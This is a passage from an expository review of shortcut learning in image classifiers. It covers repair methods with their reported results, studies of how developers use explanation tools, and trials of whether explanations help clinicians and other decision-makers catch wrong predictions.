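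Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) changes the goal of training. Instead of minimising the average loss, it minimises the loss $L_g$ of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

In practice, each training step uses all the groups but gives more weight to those with high losses so far. A large network can memorise a handful of rare images and bring their loss to zero without learning anything general, so Group DRO needs strong limits on the size of the parameters. It can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ images, where $C$ is a constant. This term is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392.

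Both methods still need a diagnosis, because someone has to label which images contain the shortcut. Heat maps can provide that information, but so can hospital records or a test on outside data.

### A comparison on small data sets

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs in April 2026, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used five image data sets, each with one shortcut:

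- In Squares, the network judges the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- In Smiling, the shortcut is how bold a watermark is.
- In Blond, the network recognises blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender.
- In Camelyon17, the network looks for breast cancer in tissue images, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
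- In Follicles, the network classifies the growth stage of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut is their size.

The first four come in two versions of 1,000 images each. The symmetric version has two rare groups, each with 1% of the images, and the asymmetric version has one. Each version had 800 images for training and 200 for choosing settings, so a rare group had eight training images and only two for choosing settings. Follicles has a single version with 1,507 images, and its smallest group makes up 7.8% of them.

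The table gives average group accuracy in per cent, with worst-group accuracy in brackets. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Data | Unrepaired | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
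| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
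| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. RR-ClArC had the highest worst-group accuracy in three. CFKD's clearest success was on symmetric Squares, where worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 88.3%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while the average stayed at 75.4% because other groups improved. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue images and found them plausible, but couldn't work out why worst-group accuracy had fallen.

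Many of the differences are small enough to be chance. For Squares, the researchers also ran the repairs with labels from SpRAy, the method that groups heat maps. Those labels were almost perfect, so the second run was nearly a repeat of the first. But RR-ClArC's score rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the symmetric version, and P-ClArC's fell from 85.2% to 76.2% on the asymmetric one. CFKD beat the next-best method by more than nine points in only two of its six wins.

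A likely reason is that settings were chosen using only two images per rare group. A model that classifies only 30% of a rare group correctly still has a 9% chance of getting both images right. Out of 50 such models, four or five would look perfect on that group. This hurts P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most, because developers have to try many combinations of settings for them. On Follicles, one different setting would have raised P-ClArC's result from 76.6% to 81.1%, but the worse model scored better on the validation images.

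The comparison also favoured CFKD because its teacher was an oracle, a network trained on data without the shortcut, rather than a person. CFKD therefore benefited from balanced data that the other methods did not use. The generator made four edits for each of the 1,000 images, so a human teacher would have had to judge 4,000 edits.

Last-layer retraining had no held-out data, although its developers recommend using such data. For most versions it used 32 training images, which the networks usually already classified perfectly, so there was almost no error to learn from. On Follicles it had 372 images and finished only 1.2 points behind CFKD.

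The study is not an independent test of CFKD either. Bender developed the method, and both researchers co-authored the 2025 paper. CFKD's scores are identical for all five versions that appear in both papers, which suggests they come from the same runs. Last-layer retraining on symmetric Camelyon17, however, scored 71.9% in the first paper and 63.2% in the second.

### When the labels come from explanations

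The runs with true group labels test what happens after a perfect diagnosis. The runs with SpRAy labels are closer to a developer's situation, but SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 images in the group of unsmiling people with bold watermarks, but only 20% belonged there. It found no usable groups in either version of Blond, where it often sorted people by background colour instead of gender. In one version of Camelyon17, a black bar across a few images drew attention away from the colour cast.

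Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers adjusted the settings many times and drew the groups by hand. They knew which shortcut to look for, and a developer who didn't would probably do worse.

Even with imperfect labels, the four methods that need them raised average group accuracy above that of the unrepaired network in 19 of 20 cases across the five versions. However, they lowered worst-group accuracy in four cases. RR-ClArC on Follicles lowered both measures.

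### Deleting concepts and pruning data

Some models make the shortcut easier to label. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for concepts people can name, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "forest", and a simple final layer predicts the class from those scores. An expert can delete "forest" from a bird classifier and use the model's "forest" scores to find the affected training images.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to delete unsuitable concepts from concept bottleneck models. The Waterbirds dataset they used mostly shows water birds against water and land birds against land. In the model that used about 10 to 30 named concepts, deletion alone lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%, because the model had relied so much on backgrounds that little useful remained. Ordinary retraining raised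 worst-group accuracy to 33.2%, but the model began relying on new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", in place of the deleted ones.

Their own method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts' scores to reweight the training images. It trains a small classifier to tell the real data from a copy with shuffled class labels. Each image's weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the estimated probability that its class and concept scores come from the shuffled copy. Suppose that of 100 images, 45 show water birds on water, 45 show land birds on land, 5 show water birds on land, and 5 show land birds on water. Shuffling would put about 25 in each group, so the common images get a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and the rare ones get 25/5, or 5. CBDebug also blends pictures of the deleted concepts into some of the low-weight images, then retrains the model.

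This raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9%, though with a standard deviation of 16.2 points between sessions. Reweighting alone reached 55.6%, so the blended pictures didn't help here. In a second model with 100 to 200 concepts, they did, and the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 79.4%.

Pruning the data removes the shortcut before the model can use it, as the crowd workers did when they deleted words from newsgroup posts. Images have no words to delete, but Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, offer a substitute. Their method, DictXAI, writes an input $x$ as a sum of a few elements $d_j$ from a fixed dictionary, such as edges at particular positions, plus a remainder $d_0$:

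$$x=d_0+\sum_j\alpha_j d_j$$

It then attributes the prediction to the elements instead of to single pixels. To remove an unwanted element, the developer subtracts $\alpha_j d_j$ from the input. Schnake and colleagues argue that this stops the model from recovering the shortcut through another internal route, which can happen when a developer suppresses one direction in the activations. The same subtraction could clean a training set, but it would also discard valid information if, for example, the same edge belonged to a watermark in one image and a tumour in another.

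### Editing the weights

A developer can also change the parameters directly, without further training. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, gave this task to AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5. They planted faults that can occur when someone moves a vision model to a new system, such as reversed colour channels, flipped filters or shifted class numbers. An agent could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times. In most rounds it wasn't told whether there was a fault.

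One planted fault added 6 to an object detector's score for "background". Two of the three agents found it without using any labels, by summing the class biases. The gradient for the bias of class $k$ is $p_k-1$ if $k$ is the correct class and $p_k$ otherwise, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability. These gradients sum to 0 because the probabilities sum to 1, so biases that start near zero should still sum to about zero after training. The agents found a sum of 6.03, all of it in the background entry, and subtracted it.

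A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least 80% of the lost performance. Success closely followed the quality of the diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Models repaired |
|---|---|
| Correct | 115 of 124 |
| Partly correct | 8 of 25 |
| Wrong | 0 of 13 |

These figures don't show how much a better diagnosis would have helped, since a fault that is easy to identify may also be easy to undo. But edits that Li and colleagues built from the known cause nearly always restored the model fully, which suggests that diagnosis was the main difficulty. The agents also tended to stop too early. When a model had both a shuffled layer and a single flipped filter, they missed the filter in all 12 runs on two of the models.

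An agent wasn't always necessary. A script written later, with knowledge of the faults, repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with the agents' 33. On five new kinds of fault, the agents repaired all 15 models, but the script repaired only four.

The study provides little evidence about shortcuts. Its agents diagnosed faults from weights and activations rather than local explanations. Every fault had also damaged a model that used to work, whereas a network that has always relied on watermarks has no earlier, sound state to restore.

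### What to change, and what it can break

Editing is therefore the best choice when something has altered a sound model, a known operation can reverse the change, and the developer has no saved copy to restore.

When a model relies on a shortcut, retraining only the last layer is a sensible first attempt at a fix. Plumb and colleagues found that SPIRE worked better in their controlled tests when they retrained only the last layer. In Delzer and Bender's tests on Squares, last-layer retraining reached 52.1%, while CFKD, which also changed only the last layer, reached 94.5%. The network's activations must therefore already have contained the square's brightness, and the training examples made the difference. This counts against Delzer and Bender's suggestion that last-layer retraining did badly because brightness is a simple feature that the network may represent best in earlier layers.

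Before changing more of the network than its last layer, a developer should collect or generate images that break the pattern and keep some of them out of the original training. If the last layer still fails after being refitted with plenty of these images in every group, the network may never have learned the valid feature, and it makes sense to retrain the whole network with those images included.

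Some of these repairs improved one measure and worsened another. Group DRO raised average group accuracy on symmetric Smiling from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. On a set of celebrity portraits, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

Repairing a model that has no fault can also do harm. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of fault-free image classifiers on a few hundred labelled images, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 13 points. The agents left all 21 fault-free models in the study unedited. A developer who isn't sure of a diagnosis can estimate this risk by applying the planned repair to a similar model without the fault.

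## How developers use explanations at work

Developers at work first have to suspect that a model relies on a shortcut, whereas the researchers in most repair experiments already knew which shortcut to remove. Most of the evidence on how developers come to suspect one is from interviews, surveys and sessions in which people think aloud while they examine a model.

### Who sees the explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). About 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools, and many of them hoped such tools would show why their models did badly on certain inputs. The other 30 or so came from about 20 companies, universities and non-profits, some of which had deployed explanations.

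In this second group, explanations of single predictions went mostly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before deployment. Engineers read the explanations in five of the researchers' eight examples, and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators read them in the other three, but no explanations went to loan applicants or patients.

The interviews suggest several obstacles to using explanations. Explanations often conflicted with experts' beliefs about their field, partly because models had learned accidental patterns, so some organisations had experts vet the explanations first. Finding the most influential training examples took too long for a live service, realistic counterfactuals were hard to generate, and some explanations risked exposing private data.

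Many of these organisations tried to minimise the gap between explanations and expert intuition. Such a gap can help a developer find faults, but it is a poor basis for choosing an explanation method. If a model relies on a shortcut, the method that agrees best with the experts may fail to reveal the shortcut.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. They distinguish between people who build a model, people who try to break it and people who use its output. These groups used explanations to compare their ideas of how the model should behave, and to build trust in each other as well as in the model. An explanation can serve these purposes even if it is unfaithful to the model. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and invited people with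 experience of interpretability problems, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are.

Studies of text models usually let people respond to explanations with only a few kinds of feedback. In the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, people corrected labels, marked words that the model should ignore, adjusted the weights of words, switched off internal features or wrote rules. Some studies collected this feedback from recruited participants or crowd workers, and others simulated it. Simulating feedback costs less than paying people for it, but doesn't account for the chance that a person will misread the explanation.

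More recent evidence on who reads explanations is limited. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, 34 of whom had used methods that explain a model after training. Of those 34, 21 said their explanations were for machine-learning specialists, 17 for experts in other fields and 10 for non-experts (they could choose more than one). Specialists were still the most common audience, but by a much smaller margin than in 2020. However, 24 of the 34 worked at universities and only six in industry, so the survey doesn't establish whether companies now show explanations to more people.

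### The spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly went wrong in their work. They built these problems into a study with 11 data scientists, who examined census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model, and five used SHAP plots of a more complex model. The researchers asked each participant a question about each problem and counted the problem as noticed if the participant showed any confusion or suspicion.

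| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours grouped into four broad bands | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 data today | 10 |
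| Too few cases | A request to improve the model from explanations of 20 errors | 8 |

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. This overstates what they found in the plots, because they could realise without them that data from 1994 might be out of date or that 20 errors were too few. For the four faults in the data itself, participants scored 11 out of 44, although the questions pointed them to the right features. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

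The incorrect ages made predicted income jump at 38. One participant saw this and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on age, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test could only confirm that the plot matched the incorrect data.

The researchers then ran an online survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half of them saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they didn't rate it less ready for deployment and were no more likely to express suspicion. About two-thirds of all respondents gave ratings on the "ready" side of the scale. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation meant.

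People with more experience gave lower readiness ratings. The ratings might also be lower at work, where deploying a bad model has consequences.

Neither study had a group without explanations, so they can't show whether the plots made people better or worse at judging the model. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that included this control group, in which 119 practitioners answered questions about a data set and a model. Those given static plots, from either an additive model or SHAP, spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools from Google and Microsoft did not solve the problem and took more mental effort to use.

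The researchers attribute this to people settling for an answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger will survive, and the task is to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Lowering the fare reverses it. Raising the age to 70 sounds plausible because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it doesn't work for someone in first class. A plot of the general effect of age makes the wrong answer easy to accept, whereas rerunning the model with the new age would expose the mistake.

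This is the strongest evidence that explanation tools can make developers less careful. The task was to answer questions about how a model worked, so it didn't directly measure whether developers miss more faults.

Experience seems to change the kind of mistake data scientists make with explanations. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore the Titanic data with SHAP. Novices tended to accept the plots as true and build stories around them. Experts started from their own hypotheses and often ignored SHAP in favour of their own code. Some plots showed odd patterns that came from the data or the model, but several experts took these as evidence that SHAP was unreliable, and so dismissed a clue to a real fault. Only two recognised where the patterns came from.

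Novices averaged 80.9% on ten questions at the end, and experts averaged 74.2%. With 23 people, that gap could easily be chance. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices also rated explanations more favourably than ten experts did, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

### What computer-vision developers look for

For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to judge whether a company could deploy a model built by an intern. In this imaginary scenario, the model recognises rooms to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. Participants saw the model's accuracy, a table of the rooms it confused, and sample pictures with its predictions. The researchers had chosen pictures that suggested the model might rely on shortcuts, such as a television in every living room and in no other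 kind of room. The training pictures were polished photographs from the web, quite unlike the snapshots that blind users would take at home.

Most participants concentrated on wrong predictions. Only two worried about natural changes in the images, such as poor light. About three-quarters of the 14 participants with moderate or high computer vision experience discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewer prompted them. One participant said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore" (saliency maps are heat maps). Developers with this habit would miss faults that don't show up in a good test score, such as a model's reliance on the copyright tag in the horse pictures.

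A few participants had a more considered reason for not inspecting features. They would test the model on new pictures that represented its actual use and, if it did well, accept whatever features it relied on. This is sensible when such pictures are available, but contracts or privacy rules can make them impossible to collect.

Heat maps were almost the only explanations participants mentioned using. Less experienced people used them only to look for unsuitable features. Some of the more experienced also judged a map by its overall shape. One took very small highlighted areas as a sign that the model had overfitted, though the study didn't check whether this rule of thumb works. Others looked at a random sample of maps as a final check before deployment. Most participants also used maps to explain a model's performance to clients or colleagues.

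Only three participants described testing a hypothesis directly. One, who suspected that a model recognised kitchens by the colour white, would mask everything that wasn't white and see whether the predicted probability rose. The other participants would typically go straight to a correction, retrain the model and check whether it improved. This takes more computing than editing a few pictures and is a weaker test, because extra training can improve a model even if the diagnosis is wrong, as the experiments on language models showed. However, participants were describing what they would do with a model they couldn't run, and they might test more or less with a real one.

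In an earlier study, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) had 18 practitioners examine a real model that identifies bird species. The researchers built them a tool that combined heat maps with text and summaries over many pictures. The tool was designed to show, for example, how often the model looked at a cactus when it identified a Gila woodpecker, so that people didn't have to infer this from one heat map at a time.

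Two-thirds of the participants identified faults correctly, a better result than for the census data. Others named the wrong fault because they read the explanations as confirming what they already believed. The summaries may have helped, since a count across many pictures is harder to explain away than a single heat map. But the models and faults were different, and again there was no group without explanations.

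### Feeling helped and finding faults

People who use explanations generally say they are useful. In the 2026 survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Yet 15 of the 34 reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. They gave these answers when asked how they had evaluated whether their explanations were correct:

| Check (more than one answer allowed) | Respondents (of 34) |
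|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 13 |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did no check, but the explanation matched their expectations | 5 |
| Did no check, and weren't sure it was correct | 3 |

The most common check measures whether an explanation is plausible, rather than whether it is faithful to the model. For example, a heat map that correctly showed a network relying on chest drains would fail a comparison with a radiologist's knowledge. Respondents also tended to choose methods for practical reasons. Eighteen mentioned ease of use or good documentation and 16 mentioned popularity, but only 10 said rigorous research supported their choice.

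Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Recruiting online has other risks. Naqvi and colleagues' first round of recruitment brought in 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews showed that most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts.

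Think-aloud sessions reveal things that a questionnaire can't, such as a participant noticing the spike at 38 and then persuading themselves it isn't a problem. But the interviewer's questions can change what participants do, for example by prompting them to consider hidden faults for the first time. Neither method can measure how many faults developers miss in their own models, because nobody knows how many there are. Missed faults can be counted only in studies where the faults are known, such as the one with the altered census data.

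The two kinds of evidence mostly agree where they overlap. In the experiments with dog-breed classifiers, some participants saw that the heat map marked the wrong part of the picture and still recommended the model. In the survey of 197 practitioners, scrambled plots lowered confidence in the model but not ratings of its readiness. In both cases, an odd explanation made people uneasy without leading them to reject the model. A team that relies on explanations to catch faults therefore needs a rule for what to do when one looks wrong, such as requiring someone to test each suspicion before deployment.

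## Trials with people who act on predictions

A developer who has confirmed a fault may hope to avoid retraining by showing users an explanation of each prediction. A doctor or loan officer who reads the explanation might notice that the prediction rests on a shortcut and overrule it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The risk is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong predictions.

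### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this hope in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

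The first two cases came without AI predictions and served as a baseline. Three of the next six came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions without them. One biased model had learned to predict age, but the researchers presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heat maps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

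Baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how far accuracy moved from there, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Predictions from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a 7.2-point gain would undo less than two-thirds of the loss. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the biased model mainly reduced specificity, the share of absent conditions that clinicians correctly rule out, so they diagnosed more illnesses that patients didn't have.

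Jabbour told the magazine that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. The study was a web survey with fairly young participants, and each saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to learn how the model behaved. Clinicians at work might do better, or they might do worse because they are busier. On the study's central estimates, predictions without heat maps would do more harm than good if the bias affected more than about a fifth of cases.

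### Coefficients that distracted people

The clinicians may have had trouble because the heat maps are hard to read and not always faithful to the model. Those flaws can't explain the results in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which used a linear model whose coefficients describe exactly how it reaches each prediction.

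In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's coefficients. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which is reasonable for ordinary apartments but far too much for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But for the three-bathroom apartment, the estimates of people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than the estimates of people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients made the worst estimates and people with no model made the best.

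The remaining experiments suggest why. When 1,000 new participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, seeing the coefficients no longer made its errors harder to correct. In the last experiment, participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people, who then failed to notice the strange layout.

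The researchers used the same coefficients to work out which apartments the model would get wrong, but people trying to price an apartment mostly couldn't find the weakness there. When the developer already knows about a fault, a warning on the affected cases therefore looks more promising than an explanation on every case. The warning has to be specific, because general scepticism can reduce accuracy. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

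### Explanations and team accuracy

Many earlier studies reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, people with AI support 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. On a task like that, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will look helpful, even though using the AI alone would give better results.

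Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Adding LIME highlights gave 88%, not a significant difference, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

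The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes was about 5% higher with these explanations than with the AI's confidence alone. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less.

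Participants rated explanations by a human expert as more useful than the AI's (on beer reviews, 53% found the expert's useful, against 38% for the AI's), but they didn't make more correct decisions with them. Another version also gave reasons for the second-best answer when the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI's prediction less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

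Confidence scores take little computation and did as well as explanations here. They are less likely to help when a model relies on a shortcut, because a model that has learned to treat a hospital tag as a sign of disease can give wrong predictions high confidence scores.

### Reviews and newer trials

Reviews of later work are mostly consistent with the findings of Bansal and colleagues. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that people did better with explained AI predictions than with no support, but only a little better than with predictions alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the published average may be too favourable.

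In a medical imaging study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias. Another of the eight found that counterfactual images gave 118 non-experts more understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME did. Those improvements don't show that anyone would catch a wrong prediction.

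Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in almost every study that tested it, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Some studies give participants only correct advice, so they can't reveal over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from one such study.

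In some trials, however, explanations helped people deal with wrong predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a trial that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training reading radiology reports. When both the person and the model were wrong, an explanation sometimes led the person to the right answer, possibly because a bad explanation makes people think again. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, on diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, found weak evidence of a similar effect. After a wrong prediction, participants' confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one, but the standard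 errors were large.

Explanations written by language models carry a further risk because they can be fluent even when the prediction is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It also proposes offering supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, so that people are less likely to dismiss good advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when its predictions came with explanations, but their accuracy hardly changed. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. This breakdown was exploratory, but Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with highlighted words.

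*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that such studies may underestimate human–AI teams because people need feedback to learn when to trust advice. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they were right, and explanations still didn't help. But their participants spent about 13 minutes on the task, whereas a clinician might use a tool for years.

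### Similar cases and an input editor

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave doctors explanations closer to their usual way of reasoning. Their network classifies single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram as normal or as one of three kinds of abnormal beat. For each new heartbeat, the interface finds the 50 training examples that the network represents most similarly and displays their shapes and labels. If 45 of the 50 are normal, the prediction "normal" is fairly reliable. If only 25 are, the doctor can look at what separates the normal examples from the rest.

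An editor also lets the doctor stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the heartbeat and see how the matches change. One participant guessed that the model had classified a beat as abnormal because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would change the classification to normal, which it did. The mathematical results support using direct queries like this one rather than attribution scores.

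Eleven physicians and three medical students tried both versions, as well as an ordinary display with LIME highlights and a probability. Each display came with 12 heartbeats, four of which had wrong predictions. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model:

| Prediction | LIME highlights | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
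| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown LIME explanations, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Half of them persuaded themselves to abandon a correct first impression at least once. One began to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found reasons to agree.

Showing participants similar heartbeats reduced their agreement with wrong predictions but not with right ones, which is what an explanation should do. But each display received only 56 judgements of wrong predictions, and the results varied widely between participants. Participants who didn't agree with a wrong prediction often wanted more information rather than giving the correct diagnosis. The study also had no display with the prediction alone, so part of the difference between similar heartbeats and LIME could come from LIME increasing agreement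 with wrong predictions. Everyone used the editor last, and it didn't lower agreement with wrong predictions any further.

It is less clear whether similar cases would expose a shortcut. If a network has learned to recognise band-aids, the most similar training pictures may all show band-aids and be labelled "benign". The doctor would then see only cases that support the wrong answer, although the band-aids in them would be a clue to the reason. In the dog-breed experiments, people who saw the most influential training images rated a faulty model no lower than a sound one.

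### Correcting what people read into an explanation

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One participant saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that the applicant should increase them. But the same attribution is compatible with a score that rises, falls or stays the same when a feature increases, as the three blood-test models showed. Showing several explanations side by side didn't reliably correct such mistakes, because people used the new ones to confirm what they already thought.

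The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and supplies an explanation that can. In an online study, 316 people practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two others, without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the results for people who saw feature-importance scores:

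| Questions | No chatbot | Chatbot that only states the limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation contains the answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Explanation doesn't contain the answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Accuracy rose on both kinds of question, so people hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, so some of the gain may come from the extra practice. The gain is still large, and it shows that misreadings can be partly corrected. But nobody in the study had to accept or reject a prediction, so we don't yet know whether people who read explanations more carefully also catch more errors.

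### How an average can hide the damage

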